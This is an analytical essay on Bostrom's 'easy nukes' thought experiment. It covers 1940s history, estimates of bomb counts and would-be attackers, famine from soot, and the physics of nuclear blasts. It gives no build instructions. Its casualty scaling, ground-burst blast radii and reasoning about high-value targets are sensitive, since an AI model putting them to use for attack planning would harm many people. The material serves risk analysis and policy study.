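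Warren added that he worried less about the deaths of 50 to 75 million people than about the loss of resources. That many deaths would have been 2 or 3 per cent of humanity at the time, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. But the bombs would have fallen on the most productive places, and a world without its main ports and industrial cities could have lost half its output for a decade. In the 1940s, easy nukes might therefore have reached Bostrom's economic threshold long before the one for deaths.

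### The police state that Condon expected

Bostrom calls the next stage "the optimistic scenario". The authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone digitally. (The last of these did not exist in the 1940s, when a police state had to rely on informants and paper files.)

The physicist Edward Condon had made much the same forecast in 1946 in his essay "The New Technique of Private War." It appeared in *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), a paperback collection that also included essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and Bohr. Condon was the director of the National Bureau of Standards and, according to the record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), the committee's scientific adviser. He had been at Los Alamos in 1943 but left after six weeks, partly in protest at the secrecy rules.

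Time's *Science*, a review from the same year, quotes Condon's main argument. He feared that saboteurs would hide atomic bombs all over the United States before a war and set them off on a chosen day. Any house could hide one, and a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT would fit "under the counter of a candy store." A target would be safe only if nobody could bring anything within a mile of it. (Seven circles of that size would cover an area as large as Manhattan, so this could protect a fort but not a city.) Condon wrote that the United States would have to become a tighter police state than any in history to guard against such sabotage.

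Oppenheimer told senators in 1946 that three or four men could smuggle a bomb into New York and destroy the city, according to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Terrorism* reports early Cold War fears that the Soviet Union would smuggle in bombs. In *Intelligence Estimates of Nuclear Terrorism*, Zenko (2006) reviewed five decades of declassified estimates and found that American officials had regularly worried about a clandestine nuclear attack since the first bombs.

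The attack with hidden bombs that Condon warned of never came. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a Yale study, gave a good reason to doubt that it would. If an aggressor hid bombs in dozens of cities, the discovery of a single one would ruin the plan and warn the victim. A surprise attack by air would be more practical, except against ports. This is a convincing answer to Condon, who had a hostile government in mind, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's bombers, who each have only one bomb to hide and no reason to care whether its discovery leads the police to the others.

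Condon predicted a police state only under a condition that was never met, so the fact that the United States didn't become one doesn't refute him. Much smaller threats did lead Americans to give up a good deal of liberty. In 1942 the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent for fear of sabotage and espionage, though it never proved a single case of either against them. In 1946 Brodie and colleagues warned that unreasoned fear of Soviet sabotage might poison political life at home. Suspicion fell on Condon himself in March 1948, when the chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security," as Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* recounts. Suspicion went this far when no American city had been attacked, and it would probably have gone much further after the loss of several.

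In *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe expected that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing any secrets. The timing was nearly exact for the Soviet Union, though most other industrial nations never built a bomb. In the same book, the radar expert Louis Ridenour thought that no defense would stop enough of the bombs.

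In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, an introduction to the 2007 edition, Ivan Oelrich calls Condon's essay "frighteningly relevant" and credits Ridenour with foreseeing cruise missiles. He is less impressed by the political predictions, since none of the contributors foresaw the division of the world into two blocs, and they expected deterrence to be much shakier than it seems to have been. Oelrich also thinks the title was wrong, because the world has so far avoided nuclear war without a world government. The contributors were some of the best-informed people alive, writing within months of the atomic bombings, but they were much better at predicting weapons than at predicting governments, which are the subject of nearly all of Bostrom's later steps.

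### Civil war

In Bostrom's pessimistic ending, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Famine and disease follow, and the fighting stops only when nobody can build a bomb any more. The survivors remember the method, so the danger returns as soon as they can make sheet glass and electricity again.

The Second World War gives some reason to doubt that states would collapse so easily. By August 1945 American bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities, and the Japanese government could still ration food, run trains and organize a surrender. But the Japanese knew that a foreign enemy was bombing them. People whose cities are blown up by fellow citizens have no such enemy to unite against, and they have good reason to fear their neighbors.

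China and Greece were fighting civil wars between 1946 and 1949, and the partition of India in 1947 killed hundreds of thousands of people. Someone in these conflicts would very likely have used a bomb that anyone could make. Nuclear civil war in some countries is therefore quite plausible, but it is a guess that it would have spread to every country and continued until technology collapsed.

### If the discovery had come earlier or later

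The year of the discovery matters little in Bostrom's story, where Szilard has his idea in 1933, but in reality it would have mattered a great deal, mainly because of what governments were doing at the time.

A discovery before the war would have been the hardest to contain. Physicists published freely, no country had an organization for keeping science secret, and Germany, where Hitler had come to power in January 1933, had many of the best physicists in the world. Every major power would probably have gone to war in 1939 with as many easy bombs as it could carry. Germany did bomb Warsaw that September and Rotterdam the following May, using conventional bombs. With easy bombs, governments might have devastated civilization before private bombers did.

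Secrecy would have had its best chance during the war, when censors were reading the mail and most of the leading American physicists already worked for the government. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, some scientists on the real project discussed not dropping the bomb, in the hope of keeping it completely secret. That was unlikely to work, since physicists everywhere knew about fission and the Soviet Union had spies. The case for silence would have been much stronger with an easy bomb, because the whole world would have learned from the first explosion that there was something simple to find.

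Governments would also have found it hard to resist using the bomb. Britain and the United States were training and arming saboteurs across occupied Europe, and a bomb made from household materials would have suited a resistance movement well. A government that broadcast the instructions could have won the war within weeks, but afterwards every former partisan, and everyone else who had listened, would have known how to destroy a city.

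After 1945 governments would have been better prepared, because everyone had seen what one bomb could do. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material under government ownership and allowed the death penalty for revealing atomic secrets with intent to harm the country. There was also no world war to make immediate use attractive. But far more people were studying nuclear physics, and The Nation's *Atom Bomb* warned after Hiroshima that the real secret would not last much longer. The late 1940s may still have been the least bad time for such a discovery. Bostrom points out that secrets are harder to keep now that anyone can publish instantly and anonymously on the internet.

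### A milder case: ordinary uranium

Bostrom's story is hopeless partly because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. A milder version of the thought experiment starts in 1950 and replaces them with unenriched uranium. In this version, anyone with a few kilograms of it and a box of TNT could cause a nuclear explosion.

Civilization would have had a better chance in this world. Governments could have seized the uranium mines, given up nuclear power and banned anyone from owning uranium, which few households had. They would also have had some time, because a bomb is of limited use to a state that can't deliver it. In 1950 nobody had intercontinental missiles and few countries had long-range bombers. A poor country with a bomb could have hidden it on a ship bound for an enemy port, but it could not have threatened a distant great power with sudden destruction.

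Uranium is harder to lock up than this suggests. Deposits exist on every inhabited continent. In the early 1950s the American government offered bonuses for finding new ones, and thousands of amateurs went looking with Geiger counters. Two and a half tons of ore that is 0.2 per cent uranium contain five kilograms of the metal and fit on one truck. A small group that could refine the metal would not need a state's support. Most people would still be unable to make a bomb, but some rebels and criminals would get one.

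The result would depend largely on how well the great powers worked together. From the most coordination to the least, the possibilities are roughly these:

1. A single world government with total surveillance, most likely set up after a third world war.
2. A close alliance of all the major governments.
3. A few rival empires that compete but punish rogue states and never arm each other's rebels.
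4. Two blocs that suppress the bomb in their own territory while slipping it to rebels in the other's.
5. Regional standoffs like the one between India and Pakistan, with the great powers looking mainly to their own borders.
6. A fragmented world in which independence movements and warring factions set off bombs whenever a local standoff breaks down.

The most likely outcome is probably that the major powers would have tried to maintain rival empires. In 1950 Britain and France still ruled most of Africa, the United States dominated Latin America, and the Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe. Fear of the bomb would have given all of them a reason to keep control. Decolonization would have come late or not at all, and a bomb would still have gone off somewhere every few years. This world would be grim, but it would not count as devastated by Bostrom's definition.

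It would also require Moscow and Beijing to cooperate, and in 1950 both were helping North Korea fight a war. Their behavior that year fits better with each bloc arming rebels in the other's territory. Neither superpower ever gave a nuclear weapon to a rebel group, though both supplied many rifles, which is some evidence that they would have shown restraint. They would have had even more reason to hold back if the rebels could pass the bomb on to others.

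### Who holds the bomb, and who gets the blame

In the uranium case, the bombs belong mostly to states, which other states can threaten, and to a few organized groups. Anybody could own one in Bostrom's case, including people whom no threat would deter.

It would be difficult to identify who set off a bomb in either scenario. In September 1949, an American weather plane collected radioactive debris over the Pacific, and scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. They could be confident partly because hardly anyone else could have done it. If dozens of countries had uranium bombs, there would be more suspects, though mining records and missing stocks might rule some out. If bombs could be made from glass and batteries, nearly everyone alive would be a suspect, and there would be no records of the ingredients to trace.

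Easy bombs would also have made relations between states more dangerous, a point Bostrom mostly passes over. A bomb in Washington during the Berlin blockade of 1948 would have looked like a Soviet attack even if a man with a grudge had built it in his garage. A government could also have destroyed an enemy's capital and blamed an invented madman. In the uranium case, states would have watched one another closely and shut their ports to ships they did not trust, which would have been easier to bear in 1950 than now because trade was a smaller share of the world economy. They would also have been tempted to strike first, because until missile submarines appeared around 1960, no state could be sure its bombs would survive a surprise attack. Closing ports would not have helped against Bostrom's bomb, because the attacker and the materials would already have been inside the country.

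### History and storytelling

Events in the 1940s support four of Bostrom's steps well: the secret gets out, confiscation misses too much, people flee, and frightened governments take away liberties. The ban on physics is storytelling, and it goes against what every government with a serious chance of a bomb did. The choice between a lasting police order and a general civil war is also storytelling. Different countries would probably have gone different ways, and many might have faced war with other states before either outcome.

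A long story also becomes less likely with every step. If each of eight steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a one-in-six chance of happening as told. But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on the whole sequence. It would still hold if Roosevelt never banned anything, or if the police order lasted in America and failed in China. It requires that enough people use the bomb once they know how to make it, and the decade provides the least evidence about this because nobody outside a government could destroy a city.

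## How many bombs, and how many willing users, would devastate civilization?

Killing 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would take about 12,000 Hiroshima-sized bombs today, or about 1,200 hydrogen bombs in large cities, counting only direct deaths. Famine or economic collapse could bring the number down to hundreds. Fifteen per cent of humanity was about 350 million people in 1945 and is about 1.2 billion now. The Hiroshima bomb killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so 100,000 is a reasonable figure for a small bomb. A hydrogen bomb in a modern metropolis could kill a million or more.

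| Deaths per bomb | Bombs needed in 1945 | Bombs needed now | Willing users needed, at one bomb each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15 per million people |
| 100,000 | 3,500 | 12,000 | 1.5 per million people |
| 1 million | 350 | 1,200 | 1 per 7 million people |

The last column holds for both dates because the size of the population cancels out. If a share *p* of all people use one bomb each, and each bomb kills *k* people, the bombs kill a fraction *p* × *k* of humanity. They reach the threshold when *p* × *k* is 0.15.

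If one person in a million were willing to use a bomb, there would have been about 2,300 users in 1945 and there would be about 8,200 today. With small bombs, they would kill a tenth of humanity in either case, two-thirds of the threshold for devastating civilization. With hydrogen bombs, 8,200 users would be nearly seven times as many as needed to reach that threshold.

### Bigger bombs and fewer targets

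This multiplication assumes that the thousandth bomb kills as many people as the first, but attackers would run out of large cities, and in the 1940s they would have done so very soon. According to a count from the 1950s, only about 13 per cent of humanity lived in cities of 100,000 or more, so attackers could have killed everyone in those cities and still fallen short of the threshold.

Cities are much bigger now, and in 2018 about 1.7 billion people lived in the 548 cities with at least a million inhabitants. Bostrom claims that hundreds of people, each destroying at least one city, would be enough to devastate civilization. To kill 1.2 billion people, they would have to kill 70 per cent of the inhabitants of all 548 cities. They would also have to choose different cities, which people acting independently would not do. If 548 attackers each picked a city at random, they would miss about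 37 per cent of the cities and hit many others twice. Hundreds of bombers are therefore too few on direct deaths alone, even with hydrogen bombs, though a few thousand might be enough.

Published estimates of war casualties show the same diminishing returns. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites Xia and colleagues, who modeled week-long nuclear wars of several sizes. The smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest involves the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies and rivals. The last column shows direct and famine deaths combined as a share of the 6.7 billion people in the model.

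| Bombs | Yield of each | Soot (million tons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 15% |
| 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 23% |
| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% |
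| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% |

The first 250 bombs of 100 kilotons kill about 500,000 people each, but the next 250 add only about 150,000 each. Larger yields have diminishing returns too, because the damaged area grows more slowly than the energy. Raising the yield of 250 bombs from 15 to 100 kilotons multiplies the energy by nearly seven but the direct deaths by only about two and a half.

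Even the largest war kills only about 5 per cent of humanity directly, a third of Bostrom's threshold. Easy nukes could do worse because the users would live everywhere, including in countries that no great power would target. A user who left a bomb on a timer could also survive to build another, as George Metesky did more than thirty times in New York with ordinary explosives. If the 8,200 users set off an average of one and a half small bombs each, they would kill 15 per cent of humanity, provided that the later bombs still hit crowded places.

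### Soot and famine

Most of the deaths in these models come from hunger, and most of the hungry live far from the explosions. Burning cities give off black soot, and if the fires are hot enough, it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. In the smallest war, the calories from the main crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

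If this is right, 250 Hiroshima-sized bombs in a single week would almost exactly reach Bostrom's threshold. That is about a fiftieth of the 12,000 bombs it would take if no famine followed.

The famine estimates depend partly on politics. They assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, and that everyone who is fed gets just enough to survive. In the smallest war, the estimated 255 million people would die because food was not shared equally, even though the world would still produce enough for everyone.

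They depend even more on the amount of soot, about which scientists disagree. The same review contrasts Xia and colleagues with Reisner and colleagues, who predict that a war would produce less soot and spread it less widely. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Ross (2025) observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually expect severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories usually doubt it. Ross is suspicious of the laboratories' motives but accepts that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel expects to report on the subject in 2027.

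The US Congress asked for a neutral review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee ran no models and largely declined to say which studies were more credible. It proposed that future studies use scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and of a single warhead. It found that predictions of how high smoke would rise are often poor because researchers know too little about how modern cities burn. It concluded that a war with fewer weapons, or with less fuel to burn, may have only regional effects on the atmosphere.

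Two features of easy nukes have opposite effects on the amount of soot. The committee expects armies to aim mostly at targets outside cities, but Bostrom's bombers would aim at cities, where there is far more to burn. But a bomb in a cellar or a parked van would probably start fewer fires than one exploding high above the streets, because the surrounding buildings would block much of its heat. The figure of 250 bombs is therefore better read as possible than as likely.

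### Explosions spread over years

The modeled wars last a week, whereas independent bombers would strike at different times. Suppose that one person in a million uses a small bomb at some point in a fifty-year adult life. At today's population, that is about 8,200 users, who would set off about 160 bombs a year, or three a week, and kill 16 million people a year. The world's population would still grow, because about 130 million people are born each year and a little over 60 million die of other causes. It would take about 75 years to reach 1.2 billion deaths, and it is doubtful that this would count as a single "destructive event", as Bostrom's definition requires.

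Spreading the explosions out also reduces the soot in the air at any time, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In the smallest modeled war, each bomb produces about 50,000 tons of soot. At 160 bombs a year, if the soot stayed up for a year on average, about 8 million tons would be in the air at any time, more than in the smallest war, which causes a famine. If the same 8,200 bombs exploded in one week, they would produce about 400 million tons, far more than the largest war in the table.

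The steady 8 million tons would build up only if each burning city sent its own soot into the stratosphere. Single fires can do this. Smoke from the Canadian forest fires of 2017 and the Australian ones of 2019 and 2020 rose that high and lasted for months. But soot that stays lower leaves the air within days or weeks, according to the National Academies report, so it would clear before the next fire. After a few years, many bombs would also fall on places that had already burned or been abandoned. A slow campaign of bombings therefore seems much less likely than a war to cause a global famine.

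Fallout would add up over time. The academies left it out of their review because Congress asked only about other effects. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded at ground level with a force of 15 megatons. It contaminated about 7,000 square miles, an area nearly the size of New Jersey, badly enough to threaten the lives of people who neither left nor took shelter. Most of the radioactivity fades within weeks, and people who leave in time survive, so fallout would probably add more refugees than deaths. But with three bombs a week, there would always be some area that people had recently been forced to leave.

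Repeated bombing is more likely than a single wave of destruction to reach Bostrom's economic threshold, the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade, because output might recover sooner after a single wave. Japan's output roughly halved between 1943 and 1945 but returned to its wartime peak about eight years later. The Japanese could rebuild because the bombing had stopped. Nobody would lend money for a new port or factory if another bomb might destroy it the next year.

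The number of bombs needed to devastate civilization is hard to estimate. About 600 cities, with roughly a fifth of the world's people, produce more than half of its output. Destroying all of them would cross the threshold at once, but attackers would not have to destroy them all. In 2006 Charles Meade and Roger Molander of the RAND Corporation studied a hypothetical attack in which terrorists hid a ten-kiloton bomb in a shipping container at the port of Long Beach, California. They estimated 60,000 early deaths, two to three million people fleeing the fallout, and costs of about $1 trillion. World output was then about $50 trillion a year, so twenty-five such bombs would have cost half a year's world output.

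Few targets are as valuable as Long Beach, and the total loss from many bombs might not equal the sum of the losses from each. It might be smaller, because a country can lose the same trade only once, or larger, because people would stop traveling to and investing in cities that had not yet been attacked. The National Academies committee warns that a shock to supply chains, finance and communications could spread well beyond the places hit, but it gives no figures. A few dozen to a few hundred bombs a year seems a reasonable guess for what would devastate civilization. If so, Bostrom's "hundreds" is plausible after all, though more because of the economic damage than the deaths.

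### People who want to end the world

The number of bombs depends on how many people would use one, and the research on this deals mostly with people who want to destroy everything. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue from the law of large numbers that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. They describe three beliefs that might lead a group to the same decision: that the world must perish so that a better one can replace it, that nature must be saved from human beings, and that reducing suffering matters above all else. A few philosophers have argued for the third belief, which could seem to justify ending all life.

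Aum Shinrikyo held the first of these beliefs. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine to cause earthquakes, and in 1995 it killed 13 people by releasing sarin on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near future.

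They take some comfort that destroying humanity is currently much harder for an individual than for a group. A group's members have to share a motive, and far fewer ideologies than private grievances lead people to want to end the world. Easy nukes would remove this comfort, because nobody would have to recruit anyone.

A handful of people among 8 billion is about one in a billion, roughly a thousandth of the one per million assumed above. But the bombers in Bostrom's example need not want to end the world. A man might destroy Chicago to punish his former employer without wanting to destroy Paris. The philosopher Phil Torres has proposed asking whether a person would press a button that destroyed the world. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this test excludes most conventional terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it.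 Many people who would not press the button might still destroy a city, so research on would-be world destroyers underestimates how many people would use easy nukes.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured four people and threw debris for blocks (Michigan Public, *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, 2025). The FBI believes he was motivated by antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children because nobody consents to being born (The Washington Times, 2025). He left a manifesto and a 30-minute recording. Baumgartner (2025), in *Lawfare*, sees the bombing as part of a trend of attacks inspired by nihilism.

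Bartkus hated human life in general and could build a large bomb, so he is one of the closest real examples of the person Bostrom has in mind. But he chose to target a clinic that stood for what he opposed. No one can know whether he would have destroyed all of Palm Springs if that had been as easy. One case is also weak evidence of how common such people are.

### Mass killers and pilots

The United States has had about 200 public mass shootings with at least four deaths since 1966. That is a little over one attack per hundred million people per year, or slightly less than one per million people over an adult lifetime. The assumption of one willing user per million people therefore roughly matches the rate at which Americans have carried out such attacks.

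Perhaps most of these killers would have recoiled from killing 100,000 people, but some wanted to kill far more than they did. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 shot 13 people dead. They had also put propane bombs in the cafeteria that could have killed hundreds, but the bombs failed. The United States also has more mass shootings than most rich countries, so its rate may be too high to apply to the rest of the world. But the US rate is high partly because guns are easier to get there, and in Bostrom's example the weapon is easy to get everywhere.

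Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because each of them can kill a hundred or more people at any time with a few movements of the controls. In March 2015, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Since 1980, pilots have definitely or probably caused six to eight airliner crashes on purpose. (Egypt, for example, disputes the American finding about an EgyptAir crash in 1999.) Airlines employed perhaps 200,000 pilots on average over that time, or about nine million pilot-years in total, so the rate is around 0.7 crashes per million pilots per year. That is more than fifty times the rate of American mass shootings.

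This difference is startling, since airlines screen their pilots and most mass killers would never have passed. It suggests that having the means constantly at hand matters a lot. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted mainly to die, and they killed their passengers because they had chosen the plane as the method. A suicidal person in Bostrom's world would have many methods that harm no one else. More than 700,000 people kill themselves each year, nearly all without killing anyone else. If one in 10,000 of them used a bomb, that would still be 70 bombs a year.

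The world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would carry out about 70 attacks a year at the rate of American mass shootings, and about 4,000 at the rate of deliberate crashes. If only one in ten of these attackers were willing to destroy a city, they would set off 7 to 400 bombs a year. The one in ten is a guess that nobody can test without giving people the bomb. Seven small bombs a year would destroy a city, or a large part of one, about every seven weeks, and would directly kill about 700,000 people a year, fewer than die on the roads.

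### Sotos's model

John Sotos has put the number of capable people and their willingness into a formula. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can end it, which bears on how many civilizations in the galaxy might be sending signals now. The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people or other actors able to end civilization, and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that civilization survives for *L* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *L*. Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime, which for small *P* is approximately

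*L* ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 for today's nuclear weapons. If each of the two had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting the final war, civilization's median lifetime would be 350 years. With 10,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, it would be 70 years, and with a million such people it would be about eight months.

The model assumes that the first attack ends civilization, which fits an engineered virus better than easy nukes. At 7 bombs a year, the formula gives a median of about five weeks, but that is only the time until the first city is lost. For easy nukes, the relevant time is how long it takes for *K* bombs to go off, which is about *K* / (*E* × *P*) years.

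| Attacks per year | First attack (median) | 1,200 hydrogen bombs | 12,000 small bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 weeks | 170 years | 1,700 years |
| 400 | 15 hours | 3 years | 30 years |

Chance affects the timing much less here than in Sotos's version, where one attack is enough and civilization may end on the first day or survive for several times the median. If it takes 1,200 attacks, the time varies randomly by only about 3 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore in the rate of attacks, which would not stay constant. Imitation would raise it, while policing and flight from the cities would lower the rate or the damage.

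### The objection that killing power has not grown

In his reply to Bostrom, Robin Hanson wrote that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do increasing harm, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend. He added two supporting quotations to *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018 the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

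Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds, because of fire. In 2003 a man with a container of gasoline set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. An arsonist in a crowded wooden city two thousand years ago could have killed at least as many. The pilots are harder to reconcile with the claim, since nobody in the ancient world could kill 150 people so reliably by himself. But even these death tolls are nowhere near 100,000.

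This is a good objection to the claim that the real world is already sliding toward easy nukes. But Bostrom stipulates that one person can destroy a city and asks what would follow, so a record of what individuals could do with rifles and gasoline doesn't contradict him. The record also doesn't show how many people would have done worse if they could. The death toll may be low because few people want to kill on a large scale or because few are able to, and Aum Shinrikyo shows that people can want to without being able to.

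A different objection is that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapons, while in the second, a quarter of the people have access to the only one. Despite its fewer weapons and users, the second world would be more dangerous if its people were violent and everyone in the first were peaceful. Torres concludes that the agents who could use the weapons matter at least as much as the weapons themselves.

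A sufficiently peaceful population could live with easy nukes, but it would have to be extraordinarily peaceful. If one person in seven million used a hydrogen bomb, direct deaths could reach Bostrom's threshold. No survey could detect so small a minority, and a country the size of Denmark, with six million people, might not contain even one such person.

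## Why can a city not be shielded from a nuclear explosion?

Strong buildings and shelters can save many of the people in a city where a nuclear bomb explodes, but no known technology can save the city itself. This is partly because of the physics of the explosion and partly because governments planned their defenses against bombers and missiles, which come from outside and take time to arrive. In the thought experiment, someone could build the bomb downtown with glass, metal and a battery.

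### Heat, radiation, blast and fallout

A nuclear bomb releases its energy within about a millionth of a second. Roughly half goes into blast, a third into heat and light, and the rest into radiation, some released immediately and some over days and years.

The heat arrives first, because it travels at the speed of light. It burns exposed skin and sets fire to curtains and paper, though almost any opaque object shields whatever is behind it. According to the *Biological Effects* chapter of the standard textbook, Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, close to two-thirds of the people who died at Hiroshima on the first day had bad burns. Many people were outdoors in light clothes on that warm August morning.

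Neutrons and gamma rays from the explosion arrive at almost the same moment and pass through wooden walls. About 30 per cent of those who died at Hiroshima had received a lethal dose of radiation, although some of them died of other causes first. Air absorbs this radiation so strongly that its range grows only slowly with the size of the bomb. Anyone close enough to a hydrogen bomb to receive a lethal dose would almost certainly die of the heat or the blast anyway.

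The blast follows at roughly the speed of sound, or faster near the bomb. Expanding hot gas drives a wall of compressed air ahead of it, with a violent wind behind. Engineers measure the blast by its overpressure, which is the pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). An overpressure of 5 psi comes with a wind of about 160 miles an hour and destroys an ordinary house.

People can withstand much higher pressures than their houses can. Five psi is just enough to burst an eardrum, and Glasstone and Dolan estimate, mainly from animal experiments, that it takes about 62 psi to kill half of the people exposed. At lower pressures, the blast kills by throwing debris at people or throwing people against hard objects. In one Nevada test at 5 psi, researchers counted up to 388 flying pieces of window glass per square foot. In another, at about the same pressure, the wind threw a standing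 165-pound dummy 13 feet before it touched the ground, fast enough that hitting a wall could kill a person. A dummy lying flat did not move. Because people can survive pressures that destroy their houses, a shelter can protect them just by keeping out the heat, radiation and debris.

Fallout comes last, and the amount depends on the height of the explosion. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, a bomb that explodes higher than the radius of its fireball digs no crater and produces hardly any immediate fallout. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that a one-kiloton ground explosion in dry soil digs a crater about 60 feet in radius and 30 feet deep. Both dimensions scale with the yield to the power 0.3, so a 15-kiloton bomb would dig one about 135 feet in radius and nearly 70 feet deep.

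### Eight times the yield, twice the radius

The distance at which a blast has a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the energy. The energy has to compress a whole volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If *d*₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces, say, 5 psi, then the distance for an explosion of *W* kilotons is

*d* = *d*₁ × *W*^(1/3).

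The radius at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so eight times the yield doubles the radius and quadruples the area, and a thousand times the yield multiplies the radius by ten. *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*, the textbook's chapter on blast, reports that full-scale tests confirmed this rule up to megaton yields. According to the Trinity Atomic Web Site, the blast from a 20-kiloton bomb exploding at 1,760 feet falls to 6 psi at 0.87 miles, after 3 seconds. A one-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield, and the cube root of 50 is about 3.7. If it explodes 3.7 times as high, its blast falls to 6 psi at 3.2 miles, after 11 seconds, so the distance and the time are both about 3.7 times as large.

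The same rule gives the effects of a 15-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one used at Hiroshima. The congressional study lists the effects of a one-megaton explosion at 8,000 feet. The cube root of 15/1,000 is 0.247, so every distance shrinks to about a quarter, and the height becomes 600 meters, very close to that of the Hiroshima explosion. The last column of the table comes from scaling the textbook's curves for an explosion at ground level, which is roughly what a bomb placed by hand would produce.

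| Overpressure | Typical damage | Radius, exploding at 600 meters | Radius, exploding on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 psi | Levels reinforced concrete | 0.3 km | 0.5 km |
| 10 psi | Destroys most factories and commercial buildings | 1.2 km | 0.75 km |
| 5 psi | Destroys most houses | 1.75 km | 1.1 km |

(Published tables differ from one another by 10 or 20 per cent, so these are round numbers.)

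A bomb that explodes on the ground does more damage nearby, but less farther out, than the same bomb exploding in the air. When a bomb explodes in the air, the blast wave bounces off the ground, and the reflected wave travels through air that the first wave has already heated. The reflected wave therefore moves faster, catches up and merges with the first into a single stronger front, which Glasstone and Dolan call the Mach stem. When a bomb explodes on the ground, the two waves merge at once, and the bomb acts like one of twice the yield exploding in open air with no ground beneath it.

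A bomb of this size placed by hand would destroy most houses over a little less than 4 square kilometers, compared with nearly 10 for the explosion in the air. Buildings would block less of the blast than of the heat, because the blast bends around obstacles. Glasstone and Dolan expect some shielding in a city but warn that streets can channel the blast and reflections between buildings can strengthen it.

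Big cities, however, are far more crowded than Hiroshima was. Hiroshima averaged 8,500 people per square mile, while Manhattan had 68,600 in 1970. At that density, the smaller circle would hold about 100,000 residents, and more people during working hours. *World War III Preview*, Time's review of *One World or None*, gave a figure of 300,000 deaths for an explosion half a mile above Gramercy Park in Manhattan. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, wrote the book's description of such an attack. The Federation of American Scientists considers it more relevant in an age of terrorism than during the Cold War.

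### What it takes to contain an explosion

A nuclear bomb is hard to shield against because it releases its energy almost instantly in a very small space. The total energy of a small bomb is not especially large. Fifteen kilotons would boil away about 24,000 tons of water, or roughly ten Olympic swimming pools. But pressures inside the explosion reach several million psi, and within hundredths of a second it vaporizes the casing and whatever is around it. A wall built close to the bomb would be vaporized too and become part of the blast.

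Engineers have nevertheless contained hundreds of nuclear explosions by setting them off underground. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, from a 1989 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes how this works. The explosion vaporizes rock and creates a cavity full of hot gas, mostly steam. As the cavity expands, the pressure inside falls, and after a few tenths of a second the gas can no longer push the rock back. The surrounding rock, which the shock has squeezed outward, then springs back and locks together around the cavity like the stones of an arch. This "containment cage" closes the cracks and keeps the gas in. It can form even in surprisingly weak rock, provided there is a great deal of it around the explosion.

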